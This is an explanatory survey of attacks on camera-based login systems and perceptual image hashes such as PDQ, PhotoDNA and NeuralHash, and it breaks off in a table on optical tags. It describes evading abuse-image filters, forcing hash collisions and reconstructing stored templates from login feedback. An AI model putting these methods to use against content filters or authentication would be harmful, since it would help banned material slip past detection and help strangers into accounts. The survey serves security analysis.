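# Robustness of image-based authentication and perceptual hashes to adversarial perturbations and spoofed images

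## How a camera-based system decides that two images match

Image-based authentication uses a photograph in place of a password, a key or a signature. A user enrols one or more pictures, the reference images, and later submits a new picture, the query image. Software compares them and accepts the query if they are similar enough. Perceptual hashing also compares images, but through short codes computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* lists its main uses as biometric login and the detection of copyright violations, terrorist content and known child sexual abuse material.

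Both kinds of system must be able to match images that are not identical. Two photographs of the same keyring differ in light, angle and sensor noise, and messaging services often resize and recompress pictures. Each system therefore needs a limit on how much two images can differ and still count as the same, and attacks exploit that tolerance.

### From photograph to decision

*Camera Based Two Factor Authentication Through Mobile and Wearable Devices* (Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar, 2017) presents Pixie, a login system in which the user photographs a small personal object such as a book, a desk toy or a clothing accessory. Users cannot reproduce the angle, distance and background of their enrolment pictures when they log in days later. Pixie therefore collects several reference images at enrolment, to sample how much pictures of that object vary.

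The software then preprocesses the picture by shrinking it to a fixed size, rescaling its brightness values to a fixed range and, in some systems, dropping the colour. This removes most of the differences between a large file and a small one, or between a JPEG and a PNG.

The software then extracts features, which are measurements that should change little when the same subject appears in a new picture. Engineers can design these by hand. Pixie, for example, looks for keypoints, small distinctive spots that a program can find again in another photograph. A neural network can instead turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An embedding of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, and training adjusts the network until the points for altered versions of one picture are close together and those for different pictures are far apart.

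Some systems compare embeddings directly, for instance by measuring the angle between them. Others first convert the features into a binary code, which takes little storage and is quick to compare. One example is ai.lock, the system from *A Secure Mobile Authentication Alternative to Biometrics* (2017), which uses photographs as passwords.

The Hamming distance between two binary codes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The codes 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh positions, so their distance is 2. Researchers often divide the distance by the code length to get a normalised distance, here 2/8 or 0.25. For codes made of larger numbers, they usually use Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

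The last step compares the distance with the matching threshold, the largest distance at which two images still count as the same. Write H(x) for the code of image x, D for the distance and τ for the matching threshold. In the definition that Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH*, give for perceptual hashes, images x and y match when

D(H(x), H(y)) ≤ τ

and fail to match otherwise. Where a system measures similarity instead of distance, the inequality turns round. Pixie replaces the single distance with a trained classifier that weighs several features at once, but it too ends in accept or reject.

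### Why an ordinary hash will not do

Computer forensics used cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, to match files long before it had perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash reduces a file of any size to a short code. It is designed so that changing a single pixel scrambles the whole code, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) explains that, in police work, these hashes are excellent for finding exact copies of a known file but useless for finding similar ones. Even saving a picture in another format prevents a match.

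In one test, researchers converted each of 225,887 images from Australian police investigations to a randomly chosen format and computed a perceptual hash, PDQ, before and after. Nearly 95% of the conversions left the hash unchanged, and 99.96% kept it within the matching threshold of 30 differing bits out of 256.

This tolerance makes perceptual hashes less secure. A perceptual hash has to change gradually as the image changes, or it would not recognise a recompressed copy. An attacker can therefore alter a picture slightly, check whether the hash has moved in the desired direction, and repeat. With a cryptographic hash, the result of one small change would not help the attacker choose the next.

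### How the main hashes are built

PDQ is the most open of the widely used designs. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of PDQ's code so that other companies and non-profits could use it and exchange hashes. According to the documentation of one implementation on the software index pkg.go.dev, the program shrinks the image, converts it to greyscale, and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 values. A discrete cosine transform then describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of the coarse patterns and turns each of the 256 strengths into one bit, which is 1 if the strength is above the block's median and 0 if not. A separate quality score marks images that are too uniform to produce a meaningful hash.

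Because the cut is at the median, a normal PDQ hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of places. Dalins and colleagues found that a converted image was often at distance 0 or 2 from its original, but never at 1. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. Dalins and colleagues give 30 as the recommended matching threshold, while the documentation on pkg.go.dev gives 31, but the two thresholds produce almost the same matches because distances are nearly always even. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be 8, and a chance match at 30 would be more than twelve standard deviations below the mean. However, when Dalins and colleagues averaged each bit over their image collections, they found that some bits leaned towards 0 or 1, most visibly in the collection with the most uniform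 subject matter. Hashes of similar kinds of pictures can therefore be closer together than this calculation suggests.

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and never published the algorithm. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from public information. The program reduces the image to 26 by 26 greyscale pixels and lays 36 overlapping squares over it, each six pixels wide. In each square it adds up the brightness gradients, the rates at which the picture gets lighter or darker, separately for the two horizontal and the two vertical directions. The four sums for each of the 36 squares make 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits in total, which is the length some papers quote. The codes vary less than this length suggests. Across 160,000 photographs, Steinebach found an average value of about 64,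 where an even spread would give 127.5, and the squares in the middle of the picture tended to have higher values than those at the edge.

PhotoDNA's method was secret until March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images.

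NeuralHash, Apple's design, replaces the hand-made transforms with a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and described it in detail in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. It takes a colour image of 360 by 360 pixels and outputs an embedding of 128 numbers. It has 1.8 million adjustable parameters, which is small for an image network. Apple used contrastive training, which pulled together the embeddings of a picture and a cropped or rescaled version of it, and pushed apart the embeddings of different pictures.

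A second stage turns the embedding into 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a hyperplane the embedding lies on, where a hyperplane is a flat sheet that cuts the space of embeddings in two. Bit i is 1 if the product bᵢ · z is positive and 0 if it is negative, where z is the embedding and bᵢ is the direction the i-th hyperplane faces. If these directions are random, the expected share of bits that differ between two embeddings equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees would flip about 10 of the 96 bits.

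An embedding that lies very near a sheet can cross it after a tiny change, even one caused by the hardware. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes a developer who observed that different Apple devices compute slightly different NeuralHashes for the same picture, because rounding errors accumulate over the network's more than 200 layers. According to the blog, Apple's scheme required exactly equal hashes, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too.

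Apple announced NeuralHash in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) as part of a plan to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud. It dropped the plan in December 2022 after criticism, Gizmodo reported. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, and that its files on Macs changed around the end of 2023.

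### Error rates and the matching threshold

A matching system can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is the acceptance of a query that shows something else; a false reject is the refusal of a genuine one. The false accept rate is the share of non-genuine queries that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine queries that it refuses. Both depend on the matching threshold. An invented example makes the dependence visible. Suppose a test produces these distances for ten genuine pairs and ten unrelated pairs:

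| Pairs | Distances, in order of size |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 24, 31, 38 |
| Unrelated | 22, 29, 33, 36, 41, 44, 46, 48, 51, 55 |

The two rows overlap between 22 and 38, so no matching threshold separates them cleanly. Counting the errors at four settings gives:

| Matching threshold | False reject rate | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | 30% | 0% |
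| 30 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 0% | 40% |

The two rates coincide here at a setting of 30, and their shared value, 20%, is the equal error rate. Researchers use it to compare systems with a single number, but that setting is seldom the right one for running a system. A legitimate user who is falsely rejected takes another picture, while a false accept may give a stranger access to an account, so designers of authenticators choose a stricter matching threshold. Pixie follows this pattern. Azimpourkivi and colleagues report a false reject rate of 4.25%, about 200 times the false accept rate of 0.02%, over 122,500 authentication attempts.

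PhotoDNA shows the same trade-off on real data. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, in which they had identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. With the matching threshold at a Euclidean distance of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the duplicates and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. Raising the threshold to 175 reduced the missed duplicates to 17.8% but increased the false matches to 32.

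The study's false accept rates, 0.001% at the lower setting and 0.03% at the higher, are shares of the images. A collection of that size forms about 20.5 billion pairs, so the same errors would be a tiny share of comparisons. The study's genuine duplicates included identical files, pictures with a different colour filter and pictures with a very similar pose. Another tester might have classed some of the missed images as different photographs, which may explain part of the gap from earlier work that reported detection above 99% at matching thresholds between 150 and 175.

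The chance of a false accept also grows with the number of reference images. An authenticator compares a query with one user's references, whereas a content filter compares it with a whole database. If each comparison has probability p of a false accept, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false accept against N references is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a billion and a million references, about one query in a thousand produces a false accept.

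Apple planned a second threshold, on the account, so that the company could not look at any matching pictures until there were about 30. In its security review, Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the database of known abuse images. Assuming a much higher false match rate of one in a million, Apple calculated that the threshold would keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

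### Evasion and collision

All of these rates are for pictures that nobody prepared to fool the system. Using terms common in multimedia security, Steinebach distinguishes robustness, a hash's ability to withstand ordinary processing such as scaling and compression, from security, its ability to withstand someone who knows the hash is there and works against it. Good robustness results are weak evidence of security, because an attacker can search for the rare change that works instead of making changes at random.

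An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually small, that an attacker chooses in order to alter the decision. Write δ for the perturbation and ε for the largest size that the attacker permits. Evasion means changing an image so that it no longer matches its own reference:

D(H(x), H(x + δ)) > τ, with the size of δ at most ε.

The result is a deliberately caused false reject. For a collision the attacker starts from an image y that does not match the reference x and alters it until it does:

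D(H(x), H(y)) > τ, but D(H(x), H(y + δ)) ≤ τ, with the size of δ at most ε.

A collision is a pair of visibly different images with equal hashes. In a near-collision, the hashes are not equal but are within the matching threshold. Such pairs can also occur by accident, as the PhotoDNA test showed.

Yang and colleagues consider collision a more complex attack than evasion, and PDQ illustrates why. To evade a matching threshold of 30, the attacker has to flip 32 of the hash's 256 bits, which can be any 32. For a collision, the hash of a typical unrelated picture starts out differing from the target's in 128 bits. The attacker has to make at least 98 of those bits match without changing the ones that already do, while keeping the picture looking like itself.

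What an attacker gains from a collision or an evasion depends on what the system does with a match. In an authentication system, a collision lets a stranger in, while evasion locks the owner out. In a filter that blocks known images, evasion lets a banned image through, and a collision causes the filter to flag a harmless one. Enough collisions can flag more images than human reviewers can check. Some filters also keep an allowlist of permitted images, and a banned image that collides with one of them gets through.

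### The size of a perturbation

Every robustness test needs a limit on how much an attack can alter the image, because replacing the whole picture would not show whether the system is robust. The literature mostly uses two measures of the alteration. The perturbation is a list of numbers δ₁, δ₂, …, each the change to one colour value of one pixel. Its ℓ2 size is the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + …, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value.

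The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures can rank the same alterations in opposite order. Take an image of 360 by 360 pixels, where each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ size of 1, the maximum, but an ℓ2 size of only 1.7. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale and hard to notice, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of nearly 20. Published figures also depend on the scale of the pixel values, and the same alteration measures twice as much if they run from −1 to 1. Some papers divide the ℓ2 size by a factor based on the number of pixels to make large and small images comparable.

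Neither measure matches human perception very well. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by large amounts without anyone noticing. Struppek and colleagues therefore also report structural similarity, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that change the decision within the stated limit, and interpreting it requires knowing the conditions for success. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for neglecting such conditions and set strict ones. In their main test, an evasion succeeds only if the normalised Hamming distance reaches 0.3 and the visible distortion stays under a fixed limit. For PDQ, a distance of 0.3 means 77 bits,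 although the recommended matching threshold is about 30. An image whose hash changed by 50 bits would therefore evade a filter at the recommended setting but count as a failed attack in the test. There is a reason for the higher threshold, since most pairs of different images are further apart than 0.3, but an attacker only needs to exceed the filter's matching threshold, not make the altered image look unrelated to the original hash.

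### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. Yang and colleagues specify full knowledge of the network's architecture, its parameters and the matching threshold. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or work on a substitute model and hope the attack also works on the real one.

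Black-box attackers can have different amounts of access. Madden and colleagues give their attacker the complete hash of each submitted picture, which is what someone would see if they could run the software without knowing how it works. A login screen reveals much less, often just accept or reject, and it may lock after a few failures. An attack's result therefore includes the number of queries it needs.

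Madden and colleagues justified their black-box setting by the secrecy of the products. Microsoft binds users of PhotoDNA to non-disclosure agreements, and Apple had replaced the version of NeuralHash that researchers had extracted. That justification has weakened because PDQ has been public since 2019, the first NeuralHash has been public since 2021, and researchers can now use the description by Deryck and colleagues to study PhotoDNA in a white-box setting. However, nobody had reverse-engineered the newer NeuralHash when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it. When a company puts the hash function on its customers' devices, attackers also get a copy they can examine.

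An attacker may know the model without knowing the reference image. Someone trying to evade a filter usually has the forbidden picture and can compute its hash, but someone trying to break into an account may know every parameter of the network and still not know which object the owner photographed.

### Where the attacker can act

An attacker can alter an image most easily in the file itself. A person who uploads a picture to a platform can set each pixel exactly before the software receives it. Most published tests of perceptual hashes assume this level of control, which is the realistic assumption for content filters because the uploader always has it.

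An attacker who faces a camera has to act on the physical scene. The attacker can alter an object, place a pattern next to it, or mount a presentation attack, which means showing the camera a print, screen, mask or other substitute for the genuine subject. Pixie's designers acknowledge that an attacker who has captured a picture of the object can get in with a presentation attack. Changes in light, distance and angle, along with sensor noise, affect the pixels a camera records, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may not survive. The attacker therefore needs a coarser alteration, or a copy of the genuine subject good enough to get past liveness detection, the check that the real subject was there at the time of capture.

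A third kind of attack, called an injection attack, targets the link between the camera and the software. The attacker replaces the camera's output with false image data, for instance by using a program that emulates a camera. The lens, lighting and sensor noise then no longer affect the image, so the attacker controls its exact pixels, as someone uploading a file does. A camera-based system that withstands prints and altered objects can therefore still accept a perturbed file, unless it can verify that the data came from its own camera.

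## Using a photograph of a secret object or scene as a password

Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar designed both Pixie and ai.lock. They wanted a login about as quick as a face scan but without its main drawback, that a stolen face can't be replaced. According to Florida International University's project page, *Pixie*, a user can swap one object for another at any time and keep several as separate keys.

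The freedom to choose any object makes recognition harder, because all faces share a layout that software can rely on, whereas the secret object may be a wristwatch, a patch of shirt or the corner of a credit card. Both designs also assume the attacker may be holding the victim's phone and can point its camera at anything.

### Pixie's matching method

Pixie calls the chosen object a trinket and treats it as two authentication factors. An attacker must have the object and know both which object it is and which side of it the user photographed.

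The software finds keypoints in the query image and pairs each with the most similar keypoint in a reference image. Many of these pairs match only by chance, so it keeps only those that fit a single change of viewpoint, such as a tilt or a step closer. The similarity of the two images is the number of remaining pairs divided by the number of keypoints in the query. The classifier uses this similarity relative to how much the user's three reference images resemble one another, so a user whose reference images vary a lot gets more leeway.

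Plain surfaces and blurred pictures have few keypoints, so Pixie rejects images with fewer than 20. It also rejects sets of reference images that look too unlike each other, and a second classifier removes further sets that are likely to cause errors. With all these filters, Azimpourkivi and colleagues reduced the false accept rate from 0.10% to 0.02% and the false reject rate from 9.83% to 4.25%. But the filters also removed more than a fifth of the reference sets, so the lower error rates apply only to objects that passed.

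The 122,500 login attempts behind these rates came from reshuffling 1,400 photographs of 350 objects ten times. Only 3,500 were genuine logins. A false accept rate of 0.02% on the other 119,000 amounts to about 24 false accepts.

### Guessing the object

A much larger test imitated a dictionary attack on passwords. The researchers tried every image in three collections of other people's pictures against the reference images of all 350 objects, for a total of 14.3 million attempts. The false accept rate stayed below 0.09% for each collection.

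| Collection | Pictures | Attempts | False accept rate | Pictures that matched several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI (small objects in varied lighting) | 24,000 | 8.4 million | 0.087% | 788 |
| Google image search (same types of object) | 7,853 | 2.7 million | 0.054% | 127 |
| Caltech101 (101 categories of object) | 9,145 | 3.2 million | 0.042% | 75 |

These rates are averages over objects that differed greatly in how easy they were to guess. The Google pictures broke 134 of the 350 objects and never broke the other 216. Azimpourkivi and colleagues report an average of 5,766 tries until success, but this counts each unbroken object as if the last picture had succeeded. The average for the broken objects alone is about 2,400 tries. A limit on failed logins would therefore stop most such attacks. At the Google rate, an attacker with three tries would have about a 0.16% chance of getting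 in.

Knowing the type of object helped attackers little. When the attack tried pictures of the right type first, for example watches against a watch, the average fell only to 5,640 tries, and the difference was not statistically significant. The attack pictures showed other watches, so the test does not cover an attacker who learns the exact model and buys one. The designers advise against common objects such as a Coke can and suggest that Pixie could refuse reference images that match a stored list of such objects.

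The pictures in the table's last column, which the researchers call master images, are a more serious weakness. They usually differ in type from the objects they match. Their clutter of shapes, letters and shadows gives the software so many different keypoints that some will pair up with almost anything. One Caltech101 picture matched 51 reference sets. An attacker who began with such pictures would succeed much more often than average.

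The matched keypoints in a master image tend to form a different shape from those in the genuine object, so the researchers trained Pixie to also consider that shape. This cut the number of ALOI pictures that matched at least five objects from 224 to 88 without raising the false reject rate.

### What people chose to photograph

CyberScoop's *Forget your fingerprint* described the Pixie app as a proof of concept. Pixie's designers tested it in a laboratory with 42 students, in three sessions over eight days. By the third session, a Pixie login took an average of 8.0 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds for a typed password in the first session. The success rates were similar, at 84% of attempts for Pixie and 88% for passwords. All but one of the participants who returned for the second session remembered their object, as did everyone in the third.

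Only 31 of the 42 participants came to the second session and 21 to the third. The researchers found no significant difference in willingness to adopt Pixie between those who stayed and those who left, but with 21 people in each group and a p-value of 0.07, this is weak evidence that the dropouts didn't skew the results. Participants were also unusually at ease with technology, since 38 of them studied computing.

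The students' choice of objects is the most informative result for security. The researchers had demonstrated Pixie with a pack of gum, and 16 participants then chose a pack of gum. Six others used a watch, the example in the app's instructions. When the researchers tested the participants' pictures against one another's reference images, they found one false accept, between two students who had photographed the same side of the same pack. But they had first removed eight reference sets for being identical, all showing the top of one gum pack. In real use, the students who made those eight sets could probably have logged in as each other.

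People choose predictable objects much as they choose predictable passwords. The attack with 14.3 million attempts could not measure this because the researchers picked the 350 objects themselves.

Pixie also has to store its reference images, and a thief who can read them learns what the secret looks like. Pixie's designers left protecting the images to secure hardware or to methods that compare encrypted images, and then designed ai.lock, which does not store the picture.

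### From picture to bits in ai.lock

ai.lock replaces keypoints with Inception v3, a neural network that names the objects in photographs. It ignores the name and uses the numbers that the network computes on the way there. In the public code for *ai.lock*, the network's last hidden layer supplies an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

ai.lock then applies principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the embeddings of many pictures vary most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. It describes each picture by its position along these directions, called its principal components. ai.lock discards the strongest components and keeps those ranked 200 to 400, probably because the strongest ones separate broad types of picture, such as shoes from mugs, which is little help against an attacker who has a picture of another shoe. The weakest ones probably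 contain mostly noise.

Random projection then turns the remaining numbers into bits, as in NeuralHash, using one random direction per bit. The method is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. As *A Genetic Algorithm Enabled Similarity-Based Attack on Cancellable Biometrics* (2019) explains, some biometric systems use it under the name BioHashing because a service can replace a compromised code by drawing new random directions.

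ai.lock has variants that use more of the picture. The multi-layer variant also makes bits from an earlier layer of Inception, which has 49,152 numbers and retains more detail about the position of shapes and textures. The multi-segment variant cuts the picture into five overlapping parts and processes each separately. A stranger's picture may resemble the reference by chance in one of these descriptions, but it is less likely to do so in several. The price is that the genuine user has to frame the object more consistently, because moving the camera shifts details from one segment into another.

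### Storing a secure sketch instead of a picture

If ai.lock stored the image code as it is, a thief could search for pictures that produce it. Hashing the code cryptographically would not work either, since a single wrong bit would scramble the result and no two photographs of an object give exactly the same code. ai.lock solves this with a secure sketch, which can absorb a limited number of wrong bits. At enrolment it draws a random string x and stores two values:

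SS1 = code XOR ECC(x)

SS2 = H(x)

In this formula, "code" is the image code of the reference image. ECC(x) is x with redundancy added by an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a phone read a damaged QR code. XOR compares two strings and writes 1 wherever they differ. H is a cryptographic hash, not a perceptual one.

For example, suppose x is 10 and the error-correcting code repeats each bit three times, so ECC(x) is 111000. If the reference image has the code 101100, then SS1 is 010100. At login, the user's new photograph gives the code 100100, which differs from the reference in one bit. Combining it with SS1 gives 110000. The software takes a majority vote in each group of three bits and recovers 10, whose hash equals SS2, so it accepts the login. A stranger's picture with the code 010011 gives 000111, which decodes to 01, and the hash of 01 does not match SS2.

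*Secure Biometrics* (2013) describes a closely related construction called fuzzy commitment, and notes that practical systems store the hash to check that they have recovered the right secret. Neither stored value is a readable image, but the two could still reveal something about the image. According to *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020), a value like SS1 reveals nothing if both the code and the error-correcting codeword are random. An image code is not random, because some combinations of bits are more likely than others in pictures of real objects.

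Choosing a lenient matching threshold for the user's convenience also weakens the protection of the stored sketch, because correcting more errors takes more redundancy, which leaves less room for the secret x. In one configuration, ai.lock uses 500 bits and a matching threshold of 0.682, so at least 68.2% of the bits must agree and the error-correcting code has to repair up to 500 × (1 − 0.682) = 159 wrong bits. The Plotkin bound, a theorem in coding theory, implies that a 500-bit code able to repair every pattern of 159 errors has at most four codewords, so x would hold at most two bits. A code that repairs most patterns but not all can hold more, though Shannon's formula for noisy channels limits it to about 49 bits.

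### ai.lock's brute-force tests

On ordinary pictures, ai.lock reached an equal error rate of 0.71%, compared with 1.87% for Pixie at its best. Its designers attacked it with more than 3.5 billion login attempts, built from over 250,000 photographs of real objects and 100,000 artificial pictures. They also generated codes directly, without pictures, to test how easily an attacker could guess a valid one.

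The artificial pictures came from DCGAN, a generator the researchers had trained on their own photographs of objects. With 500-bit codes, the attacks still broke 11 references. The false accept rate for generated pictures was 0.00002%, or one attempt in five million. DCGAN dates from 2015 and produces much cruder pictures than current generators, so this rate is weak evidence about what an attacker could do today.

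The researchers also retrained ai.lock with attack images included in the training set. This should help most against images like those it trained on. It offers less assurance against an attacker who sees the retrained system and looks for new kinds of attack images.

Changed lighting raised the false reject rate to 16.9%, so legitimate users failed about one login in six. Three tries would bring the chance of being locked out below 1% if each attempt were independent. But a user in a dark room takes all three pictures in the same bad light, so the real figure is probably higher.

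### Why 500 bits give much less than 500 bits of security

The 500-bit configuration shows that the length of a code can be a misleading measure of its security. Suppose that each bit of a stranger's picture independently had a ½ chance of matching the reference. On average, 250 bits would be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(500 × ½ × ½), or 11.2. To get in, the stranger would need 159 or fewer wrong bits, which is 8.1 standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The success rates in the tests were much higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁷ for generated pictures and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ for photographs tagged as toys.

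Taking −log₂ of a false accept rate converts it into bits of entropy, the number of coin tosses an attacker would have to guess correctly to have the same chance of success. One can also calculate how many independent bits would produce the measured rate at the same matching threshold.

| Attempts | False accept rate | Entropy | Independent bits giving that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 coin tosses | 10⁻¹⁶ | 53 bits | 500 |
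| Generated pictures | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 bits | about 200 |
| Toy photographs | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.5 bits | about 90 |

Part of the gap exists because the bits are correlated. If 500 bits come from about 200 principal components, many of the random directions point partly the same way, and a picture that agrees with the reference in one bit is more likely to agree in others. Even in the best case, with 200 independent and equally strong components, the code behaves like about 250 independent bits, and the chance of a match rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to a few in a billion. Real components are not fully independent or equally strong, so the further drop to about 200 independent bits for generated pictures is unsurprising. Drawing more random directions would make the code longer but add little information.

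The rest of the gap comes from the subject matter. Toy photographs show real objects, some of the same type as the references. Inception learned to give pictures of the same type of object similar embeddings, which helps in naming an object but makes it harder to tell one person's toy car from another's. Dropping the 200 strongest components evidently did not remove all of this similarity.

Biometrics researchers use another estimate that does not require observing rare false accepts. *WiFaKey* (2024), which derives cryptographic keys from faces, measures the spread of the distances between many different people's codes. If the normalised Hamming distance has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the code behaves like μ(1 − μ)/σ² independent bits. With a mean of 0.5, 500 independent bits would give a standard deviation of 0.022, while a measured standard deviation of 0.05 would imply only 100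 bits. The method assumes that the distances follow a binomial distribution, and it can be wrong about the extreme cases that lead to false accepts.

ai.lock's designers concluded that its entropy exceeds that of the fingerprint sensors in popular phones. That depends on which pictures the attacker tries. Judged by the generated pictures, ai.lock is harder to guess than a random six-digit PIN, which has 20 bits. Judged by the toy photographs, it is easier to guess than a random four-digit PIN, which has 13. By the same measure, Pixie had about 10 bits against the ALOI pictures. All these figures are averages over many references, so the users with the most easily matched objects have less protection.

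The difference matters most if someone steals the sketch. A login screen can lock after a few failures, but a thief with SS1 and SS2 can test pictures on another computer without limit. At the toy-photograph rate, the thief would need to try about 2,900 pictures on average to find a match, assuming all references were equally easy to match.

### Optimised attacks

All the attacks on ai.lock and Pixie used pictures that the researchers had collected or generated without adapting them to the system's responses, and none used adversarial perturbations optimised against the network. The researchers also did not test showing the camera a photograph of the user's own object, or using malware to copy the picture as the user takes it. Pixie's designers do suggest comparing a short video with the phone's motion sensor readings to check that a real person is moving a real camera.

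Nobody appears to have published an optimised attack on ai.lock or Pixie since. ai.lock's code and the Inception network are both public, so an attacker would know nearly everything about the system except the reference image. Researchers have attacked the same components in biometric systems. The 2019 paper on BioHashing and *Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020) both describe searches for an input whose random-projection code matches a target.

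*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) describes the closest recent attack on stored sketches, which concerns faces. The attack applies to systems that store the offset between a face embedding and a codeword, much as SS1 does. The attacker steals everything the service has stored, can submit other faces and see the protected output, and trains an image generator on the results to recover a face that the system accepts as the victim's. Against three versions of an earlier scheme, the attack succeeded in 61.4% to 99.8% of cases, compared with 3% to 12% for random guessing. An attempt counted as a success if the embeddings of the recovered and original faces were close enough to match.

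The attack worked because embeddings of real faces, unlike random codes, are unevenly distributed, so the offset leaked information about whose face it was. Choosing a random codeword did not prevent this. Prabhakar and colleagues propose rounding the embedding and storing only hashes of the result. This reduced their attack to the level of guessing, but the system then recognised only 67% to 89% of genuine users at the first attempt, down from 77% to 95% without protection.

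These results do not carry over directly to ai.lock. The face systems use Euclidean distance, whereas ai.lock compares bits, and an attacker could not train on objects as easily as on faces, which all look broadly alike. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that nobody can reconstruct a picture just because the system doesn't store it.

An attacker who has not stolen the sketch sees only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, found that for face recognition these answers can be enough to recover the stored embedding. Their attacker uses them to map the edge of the region that the system accepts, then works out its centre, which is the embedding. In their tests, 97.6% to 100% of the reconstructions were almost exact, whatever encryption protected the stored data.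 The attack took more than 10,000 queries, or about 2,000 when a generative model of faces was used to narrow the search.

This attacker submits embeddings directly, which someone holding a photograph up to a camera cannot do. A service that limits failed logins would stop the attack early. The attack also needs one false accept to start. Rahimi and colleagues tested systems with false accept rates of 0.1% and 1%, where getting one takes 1,000 and 100 attempts on average. At ai.lock's measured rates, it would take about 2,900 attempts with toy photographs and five million with generated pictures.

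## Recognising a tagged or sealed object by its surface pattern

Pixie and ai.lock depend on the attacker not knowing which object the user photographed. A tag on a microchip or a medicine box is in plain view, so its pattern must be hard to reproduce even for someone who can see it. Engineers call such a pattern a physical unclonable function, or PUF, and an optical PUF if they read it with light. The pattern is random because it comes from a process that nobody controls in detail, such as the tangling of wood fibres in paper.

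The maker stores a photograph of the pattern, or measurements taken from it, and an inspector later compares a new photograph with this record. The idea is older than digital cameras. Ross Anderson's chapter *Security Printing and Seals* describes how arms controllers in the Cold War identified individual tank guns by the surface of the barrel, which they could roughen with a small explosive charge and record with a laser.

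"Unclonable" is an assumption about current manufacturing, not a proven property. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) proposes an encryption scheme that needs two matching optical PUFs, so it only works if someone can make copies. According to the paper, whether copies can be made probably depends strongly on the material and the fabrication process, so engineers must judge each case separately.

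The comparison also has to tolerate ageing, such as particles shifted by heat or scuffed packaging, and differences between the inspector's camera and the one used at enrolment. It should still reject a tag that somebody has cut, moved or replaced. No matching threshold can do both if heavy wear changes the pattern as much as careful tampering does.

### RAPTOR's gold particles

RAPTOR, a system from Purdue University, is meant to detect counterfeit and tampered chips. *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its tag, which is made of gold particles 75 nanometres across. The researchers let a drop of liquid containing the particles dry on silicon, which leaves the particles in random positions. A dark-field microscope then lights the surface so that only scattered light enters the lens, and the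 particles appear as bright spots on a black background.

A neural network separates the spots from the background, and the software records each spot's centre and radius. It keeps the 56 largest spots and lists the distance between every pair in a table called the distance matrix. Turning or shifting the chip under the microscope moves all the spots together and leaves these distances unchanged.

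To compare two matrices, RAPTOR matches the spots in the new picture to those in the old one. It does this with an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others. The weights depend on the spots' radii, so RAPTOR treats spots of similar size as likely matches. A classifier then labels the change as natural wear or tampering.

The researchers compared RAPTOR with three older measures. The Hausdorff distance pairs each old position rᵢ with the nearest new position r′ⱼ and takes the largest of the resulting gaps:

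H(r, r′) = maxᵢ minⱼ d(rᵢ, r′ⱼ)

The average Hausdorff distance takes the mean of the gaps instead. The Procrustes distance first rotates, shifts and scales one pattern to fit the other as well as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain.

| Method | Accuracy | RAPTOR's lead, by subtraction | Lead stated in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 97.6% | – | – |
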